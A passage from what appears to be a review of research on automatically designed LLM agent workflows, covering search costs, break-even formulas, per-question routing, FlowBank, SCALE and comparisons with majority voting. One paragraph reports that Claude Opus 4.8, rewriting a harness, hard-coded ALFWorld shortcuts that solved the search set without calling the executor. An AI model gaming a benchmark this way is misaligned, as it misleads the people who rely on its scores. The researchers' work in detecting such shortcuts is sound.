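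Even a genuinely good parent may be a poor starting point. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied *harness evolution*, in which a model repeatedly rewrites the program around an agent. The study used four groups of four agents running on GPT-5.4 (2026), and each agent produced three modified versions. In none of the groups did the highest-scoring agent improve the most. On banking tasks, the selection rules of existing methods picked the agent with the most room to improve 18% and 9% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. On command-line coding tasks, the same rules picked it 60% and 56% of the time.

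A trained designer might learn to use its history where an untrained one cannot. Nie and colleagues found that the scores of W4S's trained designer rose steadily over successive rounds on MGSM and GSM8K, while those of Meta Agent Search fluctuated and were often zero. They compared the trained designer with its untrained version and with GPT-4o, but not with independent samples from the trained designer. Training may have improved every workflow, including the first, so a comparison with ten independent samples would show how much the revisions add.

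*SelfSearch* (2026) offers evidence that records of past attempts help. When the researchers hid these records from a coding agent that rewrites itself, its average success on SWE-bench Verified fell by 2.1 points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. The agent still inherited the code from earlier rounds, so the experiment did not compare search with independent sampling.

### What the extra rounds find

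Search seems to learn from scores. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash propose 80 programs per search for Qwen3.5-9B to execute. The average quality of the candidates rose when the search received scores, mostly in the early rounds, and stayed low when it didn't. Scores on a random subset of the questions worked almost as well as scores on all 300.

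Their own method scores the first ten candidates in full and later ones on 60 questions each, then uses extra runs to compare the finalists. It needed about half as many runs as full scoring and did better in most settings. A team with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from checking its finalists than from adding rounds.

Wang, Wang and colleagues ran 16 searches of 20 rounds each with four existing methods. The best design came from the first five rounds in six searches and from the last six rounds in eight. If every round were equally likely to produce the best design, these counts would be about four and five. So some searches kept improving until late, while others ran most of their rounds after finding their best design.

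A search can also learn things that are useless elsewhere. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in evolved programs, disabled them and measured how far the score fell. In the 21 settings with significant gains, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average. In one of these settings, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program for the tiny model Qwen3.5-0.8B to play ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The program grew from 66 lines to 503 and solved every task in the search set without ever calling Qwen. It contained a table of where each object is usually found and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning.

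The case for longer search is stronger on long, unfamiliar tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let a model rewrite its program for each game in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unexplained rules. It scored 80% higher than the same model retrying with a fixed program on an equal budget. On another set of games, EdgeBench, the gain was 11%. The researchers point out that these games are hard, have unfamiliar rules and give detailed feedback during play. A question with one short answer gives much less feedback to learn from.

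### The break-even point

Even a search that finds a better workflow has to pay for itself. Suppose the search costs $C$. The hand-made design costs $c_h$ per question and answers a fraction $a_h$ correctly, and the found design costs $c_d$ and answers $a_d$ correctly. After $n$ questions, the hand-made design has cost $c_h/a_h$ per correct answer. The found design has cost $C + n c_d$ in total and produced $n a_d$ correct answers. It is cheaper per correct answer when

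$$\frac{C + n c_d}{n a_d} < \frac{c_h}{a_h}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad n > \frac{C\, a_h}{c_h a_d - c_d a_h}$$

If the denominator is zero or negative, the found design never catches up.

Take a search that costs $20, about what Meta Agent Search spent on HumanEval in Nie and colleagues' cost comparison. Let the hand-made design answer 50% correctly at $0.002 per question, and the found design 60% at $0.0022. The denominator is $0.0012 - 0.0011 = 0.0001$, so

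$$n > \frac{20 \times 0.50}{0.0001} = 100{,}000$$

After 100,000 questions, the hand-made design has cost $200 and given 50,000 correct answers. The design found by search has cost $240, including the search itself, and given 60,000. Both cost 0.4 cents per correct answer.

Search can repay its cost only if the found design raises accuracy by a larger proportion than it raises cost per question. Here accuracy rises by a fifth, so a found design that cost $0.0024 per question would never break even. Workflows with many calls have difficulty meeting this condition. When the hand-made design is right half the time, even a perfect workflow cannot break even if it costs more than twice as much per question.

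El and colleagues compared the best design from each search with the best starting design in this way. The designs from independent sampling broke even at about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU. No other combination of question set and prompt version broke even at any number of questions. On average, the designs from every version cost more per question than the starting designs, and those from the full history cost the most.

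The costs that Wang, Wang and colleagues published for GPT-5.4 allow the same calculation with a 2026 model. Methods including AHE and HyperAgents rewrote MiniSWE (a small coding agent) and OpenAI's Codex. On the banking tasks, for example, the original MiniSWE solved 27.4% at about $0.78 per attempt. An $867 HyperAgents search produced a version that solved 32.6% at about $0.83 per attempt, which breaks even after about 8,900 tasks.

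| Tasks | Starting program | Break-even with AHE | Break-even with HyperAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | MiniSWE | 29,000 | 8,900 |
| Banking | Codex | 21,000 | 11,500 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line coding) | MiniSWE | 4,500 | 5,400 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line coding) | Codex | Never | Never |

These numbers are rough because small rounding errors in the published costs can change the larger ones by thousands. They are probably also too low, since the success rates include tasks that guided the search. Across all four existing methods, nine of the 16 evolved programs eventually break even and seven never do.

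### When cost per correct answer misleads

El and colleagues note that their measure suits tasks with a strong checker. If a program can run the tests and reject bad code, a wrong answer wastes only the tokens spent on it. In medical coding or legal work, an undetected wrong answer may cost far more than the model calls.

Let $v$ be the value of a correct answer and $l$ the loss from a wrong one. The found design then repays its cost when

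$$n\left[(a_d - a_h)(v + l) - (c_d - c_h)\right] > C$$

With the same numbers as before, the break-even point depends heavily on what is at stake in each answer.

| Value of a correct answer plus loss from a wrong one | Questions to break even |
|---|---|
| $0.004 | 100,000 |
| $0.01 | 25,000 |
| $1 | 200 |

The top row gives the same result as the original formula because $0.004 is the hand-made design's cost per correct answer. El and colleagues' measure therefore assumes that a correct answer is worth only what it costs to produce with the hand-made design. For most businesses it is worth much more, so a search that looks uneconomic on that measure could pay for itself within a few hundred questions.

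Cost per correct answer can also make a less accurate design look better. A method called A-Evolve turned MiniSWE, which solved 27.4% of the banking tasks, into a program that solved 26.3% at a lower cost per attempt. By cost per correct answer, the new program breaks even after about 19,000 tasks. But a bank that handles each customer's request once would solve fewer requests with it than with MiniSWE.

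## One workflow for a whole task or one for each question

The break-even calculations above assume that one workflow handles every question of a given kind. The alternative is to fit the workflow to each question. Even GSM8K problems differ in how much work they need, as ScoreFlow's examples showed. Questions from different fields differ more, and *HierFlow* (2026) argues that task-level workflows are tied to the domain they were designed for and often fail on new ones.

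However, questions of one kind share most of their structure. Every GSM8K question is a short word problem with a numerical answer, so the same drafting, checking and voting steps suit nearly all of them. Testing one workflow on a hundred questions also exposes bugs that would go unnoticed in a workflow written for a single question and run once.

A fixed, task-level workflow can also treat questions differently. One workflow in *FlowBank*, designed for problems from the AMC (American school mathematics competitions), has the executor classify each problem as algebra, geometry, combinatorics or number theory, then sends it to a specialist prompt. This takes only two calls.

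### Repeating the best workflow

*Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* compares ScoreFlow's per-question workflows with three uses of AFlow's workflows: the best one, the five best, and the best one run five times on every question. Qwen-Plus, a commercial model from Alibaba, executed all the workflows. The scores are F1 for DROP and the percentage solved for the other datasets.

| Question set | AFlow's best, one run | Top five, average | Top five, coverage | Best run five times, average | Best run five times, coverage | ScoreFlow |
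|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 90.3 | 89.8 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| HumanEval | 99.2 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| GSM8K | 96.6 | 95.9 | 97.4 | 96.2 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
| MATH | 82.9 | 79.8 | 87.0 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 84.4 |

ScoreFlow scores 1.2 to 1.4 points higher than AFlow's best workflow on three benchmarks and slightly lower on HumanEval. On MATH, the difference is about seven questions out of 486.

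The repeated runs are the key control because they show whether chance could explain ScoreFlow's lead. When ScoreFlow's workflow solves a question that AFlow's fails, the reason may be the tailored design or just variation in the executor's answers from run to run. Rerunning AFlow's workflow leaves the design unchanged, so any question it newly solves is due to chance. If reruns recover as many questions as ScoreFlow does, ScoreFlow's lead is not evidence for tailoring.

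On DROP, taking the best of five attempts by AFlow's workflow on each question gives a higher score than ScoreFlow's, so chance could account for ScoreFlow's whole lead. On GSM8K and MATH, the best of five scores about one point lower than ScoreFlow, a gap of about ten questions on GSM8K and five on MATH. The researchers conclude that repetition reaches coverage comparable to ScoreFlow's, which is roughly fair, but on these two sets it doesn't account for the whole lead.

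On MATH, the top five workflows together cover 3.7 points more than the five repeats. On the other sets, the difference is 0.5 to 1.4 points.

ScoreFlow's advantage over AFlow also varies between papers. On MATH, it led AFlow by 8.6 points in its own paper and by 1.4 points here. In the FlowBank experiments, with GPT-4o-mini (2024) as the executor, it trailed AFlow by two points. The papers used different models to design AFlow's workflows, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o, and using a better model to design workflows seems to matter as much as designing one for each question.

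### SCALE: predicting scores instead of measuring them

The researchers also ranked AFlow's top five workflows on every test question. Most questions had the same outcome under all five, so with ties allowed, the average ranks were close to 1. AFlow had used between 4 and 31 million tokens per question set to find and rank its candidates. The researchers therefore propose SCALE, a version of AFlow that uses fewer tokens by having the designer predict most scores.

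1. SCALE runs a few rounds of ordinary AFlow and scores those workflows on the full validation set.
2. For each later workflow, the designer (Qwen3-8B, from 2025) estimates the accuracy as a number between 0 and 1. A separate prompt gives it the code, some sample questions, and earlier workflows with their predicted and actual scores. It must answer 0 if the code relies on a missing package, an undefined prompt or an unknown operator.
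3. SCALE runs the workflow on 1–3% of the validation questions, sampled by how well the early workflows handled them.
4. It combines the two scores and continues the search with the result.

The combined score is

$$\hat{S} = (1-\alpha)\, S_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\, S_{\text{few}}, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{|S_{\text{pred}} - S_{\text{few}}|}{\tau}\,\psi,\ \alpha_{\max}\right)$$

Here $S_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction, $S_{\text{few}}$ is the score on the sampled questions, $\psi$ is the fraction of questions sampled, and $\alpha_{\max}$ caps the weight of the real runs. If the two scores differ by no more than the tolerance $\tau$, $\alpha$ is zero and the combined score equals the prediction. Suppose the designer predicts 0.80, the real runs give 0.50, $\tau$ is 0.05 and $\psi$ is 0.03. Then $\alpha = 6 \times 0.03 = 0.18$, and the combined score is 0.75.

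| Question set | AFlow | SCALE | AFlow's design tokens (millions) | SCALE's design tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 90.3 | 89.0 | 14.0 | 3.3 |
| HotpotQA | 77.6 | 77.4 | 31.1 | 14.3 |
| GSM8K | 96.6 | 95.8 | 11.1 | 4.0 |
| MATH | 82.9 | 81.7 | 30.6 | 7.0 |
| HumanEval | 99.2 | 98.5 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| MBPP | 89.7 | 90.3 | 3.9 | 0.7 |

SCALE saves between 54% and 83% of the tokens and loses 0.61 points on average. The HumanEval loss is a single problem.

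The designer's predictions contribute less than the name "calibration" implies. On MATH, a sample of 1–3% of the validation set has only one to four questions, yet scores on these samples had a correlation of 0.68 with the true scores. The predictions had a correlation of 0.05, which is almost none, and the combined score had 0.52. The predictions were off by 5 points on average, against 22 for the sample scores, so they mainly moderate extreme scores. On HumanEval, searching with predictions alone returned a workflow that solved 9% of the problems. Using real runs alone gave scores about two points below SCALE's on average across the six datasets.

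The experiments lack a control that stops AFlow after the warm-up rounds. The same study found that AFlow's test performance levels off early, so the warm-up may account for most of the measured performance.

### Why coverage is only an upper bound

The study's case against query-level design rests partly on coverage, and a team can't deploy coverage, because someone still has to pick the right workflow without knowing the answer. Take three workflows and ten questions:

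| Workflow | Q1–4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Q9 | Q10 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 7 |
| B | all right | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | 6 |
| C | all right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 5 |

Coverage is nine out of ten. Choosing a workflow at random for each question solves six on average, which is worse than always using A. To beat A, a chooser has to send Q8 to B, Q9 to C, or both, and lose fewer of the questions A solves than it gains. A chooser that gets both of those right but also sends Q6 to B, and Q5 and Q7 to C, solves six.

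The most that B can add to A depends on their accuracies, $p_A$ and $p_B$, and on the share of questions $D$ where exactly one of them is right:

$$\frac{p_B - p_A + D}{2} = \frac{0.6 - 0.7 + 0.3}{2} = 0.1$$

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Static Pipelines* that always choosing the right workflow for each question beats using the best single workflow, unless that workflow already solves every question the others solve. Two workflows can therefore disagree often, yet choosing between them has no advantage over a third workflow that solves every question either of them solves.

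On MATH, choosing at random among AFlow's top five workflows for each question would score 79.8%, the best single workflow scores 82.9%, and perfect choice would score 87.0%. A chooser has to close 43% of the gap between random and perfect choice to match the best workflow, and 63% to match ScoreFlow. On GSM8K, even perfect choice scores lower than ScoreFlow.

Research on *routing*, which means choosing a language model for each question, suggests that tailoring the choice to each question is hard. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested ten routing methods with 33 models on 21 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the average scores as 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for perfect choice. Using the model that did best on each dataset, picked with hindsight, would score 73.1, which is higher than any router. Some of the gap to 91.6 is probably impossible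 to close, because with 33 models a few will get the right answer by luck.

Routers tend to pick the wrong model for questions that only one or a few models get right, where the choice matters most. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 methods and found that many reach about the same accuracy. Larger text encoders, more training data and further tuning added 1.24 points on average. The researchers suspect that a router can't tell from a question's text which model will fail on it, and suggest also giving it part of an attempted answer.

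An imperfect chooser also limits how large a bank is worth building. *Designing Agentic AI Workflow Portfolios under Imperfect Selection and Compute Cost* (2026) derives an upper limit on the gain over the best single workflow. The limit holds however many workflows a firm adds, because each addition can also lead the chooser to pick a worse workflow.

### FlowBank: a small bank and a trained chooser

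FlowBank searches for workflows that complement each other and then trains a chooser. Its search follows AFlow for seven rounds. For the next 23 rounds, it weights each training question by $1/(1+c)$, where $c$ is the number of workflows so far that solve it, so questions that fewer workflows solve count more. The search favours parent workflows with high weighted scores, and the designer receives examples of unsolved questions. ScoreFlow's generator joins the pool as a 31st candidate, so FlowBank may still generate new workflows for some questions.

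FlowBank then tries combinations of candidates and keeps the smallest set that retains 96% of the pool's coverage on the training questions. Performance usually levels off with six workflows or fewer. A small neural network chooses among them for each question, using numerical representations of the question and of a written description of each workflow. It learns to predict a score that combines accuracy and cost for each workflow on that question, and FlowBank runs the workflow with the highest score. Choosing takes almost no compute compared with running a workflow.

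The table gives test scores with GPT-4o-mini as the executor. The average is over all 3,322 test questions, and the last row gives the cost of use as a multiple of one plain call.

| Question set | AFlow | MaAS | ScoreFlow | FlowBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.0 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 69.3 |
| AMC | 63.8 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 67.9 |
| MBPP | 83.8 | 79.1 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| DROP | 80.3 | 76.6 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
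| MMLU-Pro | 65.6 | 62.3 | 64.6 | 67.4 |
| Average | 70.4 | 68.1 | 69.5 | 73.4 |
| Cost of use | 9× | 9× | 11× | 8× |

FlowBank is the most accurate on every set and cheaper to use than the other three methods, though the cost row leaves out the search and the training of ScoreFlow's generator. FlowBank leads the next best method by more than four points on MATH and AMC, and by half a point on MBPP, which is under two problems. AFlow's top five workflows also covered much more than five repeats did on MATH, so variety helped there in both studies.

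At least one workflow in the bank solves 83.7% of the MATH test questions, but FlowBank solves 69.3%, which closes about a quarter of the gap between AFlow's single workflow and perfect choice. On DROP, ScoreFlow alone scores 82.1, FlowBank 83.5 and perfect choice 90.5, so FlowBank achieves about a sixth of the possible improvement over ScoreFlow.

Adding workflows lowered accuracy. With all 31 candidates, coverage on MATH rose to 92.0%, but accuracy fell to 68.1%. On DROP, coverage rose by six points and accuracy fell by one. The chooser trains on only 119 MATH questions, which is little data for telling 31 workflows apart.

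FlowBank also tried two bank sizes and six cost weights for each question set. The sets have only training and test splits, so if the paper picked the best combination by its test score, its figures are somewhat too high. The smaller leads, such as those on MBPP and DROP, might disappear if this were corrected.

### A separate search for every question

Lu and colleagues (2025) ran MoFlow's tree search with GPT-5 Mini in two ways. They ran one search per question set to produce workflows for all its questions. They also ran a separate small search for each of 20 questions, scoring candidate workflows on repeated runs and paraphrases of that question.

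The last two columns show how well the results held up on new inputs. Each value is the *hypervolume* (MoFlow's combined measure of accuracy, cost and three other goals) on unseen inputs divided by the hypervolume on the inputs used in the search. For the per-question search, the unseen inputs were new paraphrases of the same question.

| Question set | Tokens per question, one search | Tokens per question, separate searches | Calls, one search | Calls, separate searches | Ratio, one search | Ratio, separate searches |
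|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 5,600 | 23,000 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| MATH (hardest level) | 5,700 | 12,500 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| MBPP | 2,100 | 20,100 | 1.2 | 7.9 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| SWE-Bench | 102,700 | 115,300 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| GPQA | 2,800 | 32,500 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 1.95 | 0.93 |
| HotpotQA | 5,600 | 15,800 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

The per-question workflows used between 1.1 and 11.6 times as many tokens as the task-level ones, with no gain on the other objectives. (The paper's main text gives the upper figure as 1.6, but its table contradicts this.) They also overfitted. When the questions were reworded, their hypervolume on MBPP fell to 28% of its original value. The search probably kept workflows that had scored well by luck, because each score came from so few runs. The task-level ratio of 1.95 on GPQA reflects a hard set of 20 design questions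 and shows how noisy these ratios are.

Running a separate search for each of 20 questions used 63% to 85% as many tokens as one shared search for the whole task. A shared search therefore uses fewer tokens once a task has more than about 24 to 32 questions, even before counting the tokens used to run the workflows.

MoFlow's per-question search also depends on checking whether each attempt succeeded, so it can't design a workflow for a question whose answer nobody can check. Lu and colleagues conclude that per-question search is unnecessary. Their experiment supports that for fresh searches on these benchmarks, but it doesn't test a trained generator like ScoreFlow's, which learns from many questions and needs no correct answer to check against when it is used.

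### Text-to-SQL, where choosing helps more

The strongest evidence for fitting workflows to questions comes from text-to-SQL, which turns a question in ordinary language into a database query. Wang, Liu and colleagues ran ten workflows on questions from the synthetic dataset SynSQL. The workflows ranged from a single call to long pipelines that find the relevant tables, write several candidate queries, repair them and select one. Choosing the fastest correct workflow for each question would give 81.5% accuracy, far above any of the ten alone. Of the questions that at least one workflow solved, most were solved by only a small or moderate number of the ten, whereas AFlow's top five workflows mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions.

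Choosing perfectly for each question again gives only an upper bound, so the researchers trained a model, SquRL, to build a workflow for each question from components of existing systems. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B (2024) by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for queries that run, return the right data and finish quickly. During training they hid some components at random to keep the model from relying on only a few. Qwen-Plus did the harder reasoning inside the workflows. The table shows the percentage of correct results for SquRL and for RSL-SQL, the best fixed pipeline on SynSQL.

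| SynSQL questions | RSL-SQL | SquRL-7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78.0 | 82.1 | 4.1 |
| Moderate | 61.5 | 68.8 | 7.3 |
| Complex | 50.8 | 59.5 | 8.6 |
| Highly complex | 38.5 | 46.5 | 8.0 |
| All | 57.4 | 64.4 | 7.0 |

SquRL led by about two to three points on the older benchmarks Spider and BIRD. On Spider 2.0-Lite, which uses large company databases, it scored 49.2% with DeepSeek-R1 as the executor, against 33.1% for the best fixed pipelines. The paper's text gives 45.0% for the same result, which is still a lead of about 12 points.

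Some of the gain may come from repetition, because SquRL generates five workflows for each question and takes a majority vote over their results. It isn't clear whether the fixed pipelines also had five attempts. The experiment doesn't test RSL-SQL run five times with a vote, which would match the control in the AFlow study. The gain also depends on the size of the chooser, since a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 56.7% on SynSQL, slightly below RSL-SQL.

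### Which tasks suit which approach

Using one workflow for a whole task is best supported for large sets of similar questions, such as school arithmetic and short Python functions. On GSM8K and HumanEval, the top workflows solve nearly the same questions, so a better method of choosing a workflow for each question could improve accuracy only a little. A single workflow is also safer when only a few dozen labelled questions are available, since a chooser needs its own training data.

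Evidence supports using a small bank of workflows for question sets that mix several kinds of problem, such as competition mathematics. Before building a chooser, a team can check whether its own task is similar by running its best workflow five times on the validation questions, running its five best workflows once each, and comparing the two coverages. If the coverages are about equal, the variety in the workflows' results is mostly chance. If the five workflows cover several points more, as on MATH, a bank is worth trying, and the chooser should then beat the best single workflow on questions not used to build it.

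Evidence supports writing a workflow for each question when questions vary widely in difficulty and the candidate workflows differ substantially, as in text-to-SQL on complex databases. It can also save money, since MaAS stopped early on easy questions and improved cost more than accuracy. When tasks change during the run, as in EvoMAS, neither a fixed workflow nor one chosen in advance can use information found during the run, though the evidence for this case comes from only 43 questions.

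## Whether generated workflows beat one model sampled several times

A workflow that makes ten calls per question should be compared with self-consistency at the same cost. Self-consistency samples several answers from one model and takes a vote, with no search, training or labelled data. Many of the gains reported so far are over a single call, which is a weaker baseline.

Voting helps when the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model has a 70% chance of solving a question and all its wrong answers agree, the majority of five attempts is right 84% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting changes nothing when the model makes the same mistake every time. A workflow can do more than voting if it brings in new information, such as a test result, or splits up a task that the model can't finish in one pass.

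Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-analysed nine published comparisons of single-agent and multi-agent systems. In one of them, a study of debate by Choi and colleagues, a single call solved 67.0% of questions on average and a debate among five agents solved 71.5%. A majority vote on the answers the five agents gave before debating solved 74.7%. The debate beat a single call, but its extra rounds made the result worse than the initial vote.

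### The sceptical case

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared six automatic methods with voting over five answers. Three are Meta Agent Search, AFlow and MaAS. DyLAN picks agents from a pool during the run. MAS-Zero designs and revises a workflow for each question, then has a model choose among all the answers. MAS-Orchestra uses a trained model to assign work to sub-agents. Members of the team also built MAS-Zero and MAS-Orchestra, so they were partly testing their own work.

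The executors were GPT-4o (2024) and three models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The benchmarks, chosen to avoid the older question sets, were GPQA-Diamond (graduate science), HLE-Maths (expert mathematics), SWE-Bench Lite (real software issues) and BrowseComp-Plus (research questions over a fixed collection of documents). Each had 32 validation questions and between 166 and 268 test questions. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy, averaged over three runs, with the cost in dollars in brackets. Costs include any search for the workflow.

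| System | GPQA-Diamond | HLE-Maths | SWE-Bench Lite | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 87.1 ($7) | 29.9 ($34) | 43.9 ($15) | 83.3 ($13) |
| Voting, 5 answers | 87.4 ($46) | 33.9 ($116) | 57.1 ($286) | 83.9 ($67) |
| DyLAN | 82.3 ($38) | 35.5 ($115) | 56.0 ($227) | 76.2 ($46) |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8 ($637) | 38.2 ($1,288) | 45.5 ($998) | 71.6 ($1,370) |
| AFlow | 84.1 ($275) | 32.7 ($785) | 39.1 ($998) | 75.8 ($190) |
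| MaAS | 87.0 ($39) | 35.3 ($221) | 32.7 ($95) | 81.6 ($126) |
| Meta Agent Search | 85.2 ($832) | 34.6 ($847) | 27.2 ($125) | 67.6 ($650) |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5 ($42) | 37.6 ($147) | 41.8 ($84) | 77.9 ($87) |

On three of the four sets, no automatic method beat voting, but on HLE-Maths five of the six did. MAS-Zero had the largest lead, about seven questions out of 168, but cost eleven times as much as voting. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, DyLAN beat voting by four points on GPQA-Diamond and six on HLE-Maths, though in a single run. Most of the results support the abstract's claim that automatic systems "consistently underperform", but these exceptions make it a little too strong.

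The abstract also reports that they cost up to ten times as much as voting. For some methods, this is mostly because the test sets are small. AFlow's schedule allows up to 3,200 workflow runs on 32 validation questions, while answering the GPQA-Diamond test once takes 166 runs. If the workflow were used on many more questions, the search cost per question would be close to zero. MAS-Zero searches again for every question, so its cost per question doesn't fall with use.

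For both single calls and voting, Jwalapuram and colleagues report the best score across the entries for the different systems, which favours these baselines. Voting on five answers should cost about five times as much as one call, but on SWE-Bench Lite it cost 19 times as much. The single-call and voting results may therefore come from different set-ups, in which case voting doesn't account for all of the 13-point difference between them. On GPQA-Diamond and BrowseComp-Plus, voting gained less than a point over a single call and cost five or six times as much, so one call was probably the best choice there.

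### A task on which an expert design won

These questions may give several agents nothing to divide up, so Jwalapuram and colleagues built a data set with obvious subtasks, Synthetic Multi-Hop Financial Reasoning. Each of its 588 test questions gives a month of share prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors. The model has to find the dates on which each investor could have reached a profit target, then name the investor with the earliest or latest such date. Each investor's dates can be worked out independently before the final comparison.

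The researchers wrote their own workflow for the task. One agent turns the question into a structured list of investors, targets and rules. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third does the arithmetic with only those extracts in its prompt. A Python script runs the investors in parallel and makes the final comparison.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 |
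|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, 5 answers | 22.1 | 26.1 | 57.0 |
| Expert design | 22.6 | 36.1 | 96.5 |

With GPT-5, the expert design cost $555 and voting cost $478. The best automatic method, MAS-Orchestra, scored six points higher than voting but cost 1.9 times as much. MAS-Zero scored 33.8%, far below voting, and cost 19 times as much.

Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that workflows can work but that automatic designers fail to find the good ones. The evidence supports the second claim well. The size of the expert design's lead is harder to interpret, because the people who wrote that design also wrote the program that generates the questions, and so knew every step in advance. The expert design also had a script for the final comparison, while voting had no code. The researchers partly credit the design's success to keeping irrelevant text out of each prompt, and describe price tables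 of more than 50,000 tokens. But they estimate the average question at about 4,300 tokens, which GPT-5 can easily read at once. A single GPT-5 call with a Python interpreter would have been a useful control.

### What the generated designs contained

The researchers also took the automatic systems apart to see whether the extra agents did anything.

| System | Intended behaviour | What the researchers found |
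|---|---|---|
| DyLAN | Agents with different roles correct one another | With GPT-5, all agents agreed at once in over 90% of cases. Four identical assistants did slightly better than experts (54.4% against 53.4% with GPT-4o) |
| MAS-Zero | A verifier picks the best of nine answers | GPT-4o picked the first answer, from a plain call, over 45% of the time. Answers from the five search rounds won less than 15% of the time |
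| Meta Agent Search | Designs improve over the rounds | Validation scores often peaked early and then fell |
| AFlow | Search finds a suitable structure | 7 of 14 final workflows ran one prompt three times and combined the answers |
| MaAS | Harder questions get more steps | On BrowseComp-Plus, 74% of the steps were plain calls. On GPQA-Diamond the choice was close to uniform |
| MAS-Orchestra | Harder questions get heavier agents | It used debate more on GPQA-Diamond (85%) than on the harder HLE-Maths (79%) |

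The way MaAS learns explains the finding about it. MaAS compares four sampled workflows per question. If GPT-5 answers correctly with all four, their accuracy terms are equal, so MaAS can learn only from the small cost penalty.

The finding about AFlow is weaker than it looks because Jwalapuram and colleagues gave it only three operators on every question set: a custom prompt, step-by-step answering, and an ensemble. They left out the operators that run Python code or tests, which AFlow's best workflows for mathematics and programming had used. A search that can combine only prompts and an ensemble is likely to end up with something like voting. With GPT-5, Meta Agent Search also ran for only 5 to 15 rounds on four of the five data sets, instead of 30. Even a full search would often have picked its winner by luck, because a score near 85% on 32 validation questions has a standard error of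 about six points.

### Replies from tool-using tasks

In the papers that introduced them, AFlow beat self-consistency by about four points on average and ScoreFlow beat it by eight, both with GPT-4o-mini as the executor. In most cases, though, the workflows had a code interpreter or a test that the voting baseline lacked. Running code is a legitimate advantage of a workflow, but a single model could also run code and then vote.

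Workflows have a better chance on tasks that need many steps. *ST-Bench* (Cheng, Dong et al., 2026) contains 100 data-analysis tasks built from published Earth science, such as forecasting river flow or filling gaps in methane readings. It tests five automatic methods, each trained in two ways, with GPT-5 as the executor. A system's score on each task is the share of queries on which it produced usable numbers, multiplied by the share of targets those numbers met. These scores add up to a total out of 100. Nine of the ten configurations beat a single GPT-5 turn, which scored 11.0.

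| System | Score | Run time relative to one turn |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | 11.0 | 1 |
| GPTSwarm (adjusts the links in a graph of agents) | 32.0 | 4.5 |
| W4S, trained per task | 29.4 | 1.85 |
| AFlow, trained per task | 26.6 | between 1.85 and 4.5 |

Almost all of the gain came from producing usable numbers more often. When a system did produce them, they met between 50% and 58% of the targets, about the same as for the single turn. Trying again might therefore have worked as well. Judging by its score of 11, the single turn produced usable numbers on roughly a fifth of the queries. If attempts failed independently, two tries would succeed on about 36%, close to the 38% that W4S reached at 1.85 times the run time. Real failures tend to repeat, so two tries would probably do worse, but Cheng and colleagues did not test this. Their test-time grader compares the reported numbers with the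 targets without repeating the analysis, so plausible made-up numbers could pass.

*EvoMAS: Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes the missing control, a baseline that uses about as many tokens as the generated system. (This is not the EvoMAS that rebuilds its workflow during a run.) The baseline was the standard coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, allowed to keep working until it reached that token count. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet (2025), increasing the agent's usage from 2.7 million to 31 million tokens raised its success rate only from 70.4% to 71.4%. The generated system led by 7.7 points at a matched token budget.

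Voting works poorly on this kind of task, presumably because two correct patches rarely contain the same text. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a majority vote solved 30.3%, compared with 33.6% for a single run and 37.8% when a model chose the best of ten runs. For code and other free-form output, the fair baseline is therefore several attempts followed by one call that selects among them.

However, separating agents' information does not always help. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B (2024) different parts of the evidence for a decision among four candidates. Copies that debated chose correctly in 18% of cases and copies that voted did so in 8%, both worse than guessing. One copy that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about 3% as many tokens as the debate.

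The other common reply is that training would help, since most of the six methods above rely on prompting. *MetaAgent-X*, which trains the designer and executor together, beat a plain call by eleven points. Its designer adapted to the task, using a single agent for 55% of the APPS programming problems but only 16% of the AIME 2025 problems, where it usually added a critic. The main results have no voting baseline, so it is unclear whether sampling the same model several times would have closed the gap.

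### Why published comparisons don't add up

This question is hard to settle by pooling papers because they report different scores for the same baselines. Meta Agent Search scored 53.4% on MBPP in the AFlow paper, 68.5% in the FlowReasoner paper and 74.0% in another published result. This 20-point spread is larger than almost any lead reported in this literature.

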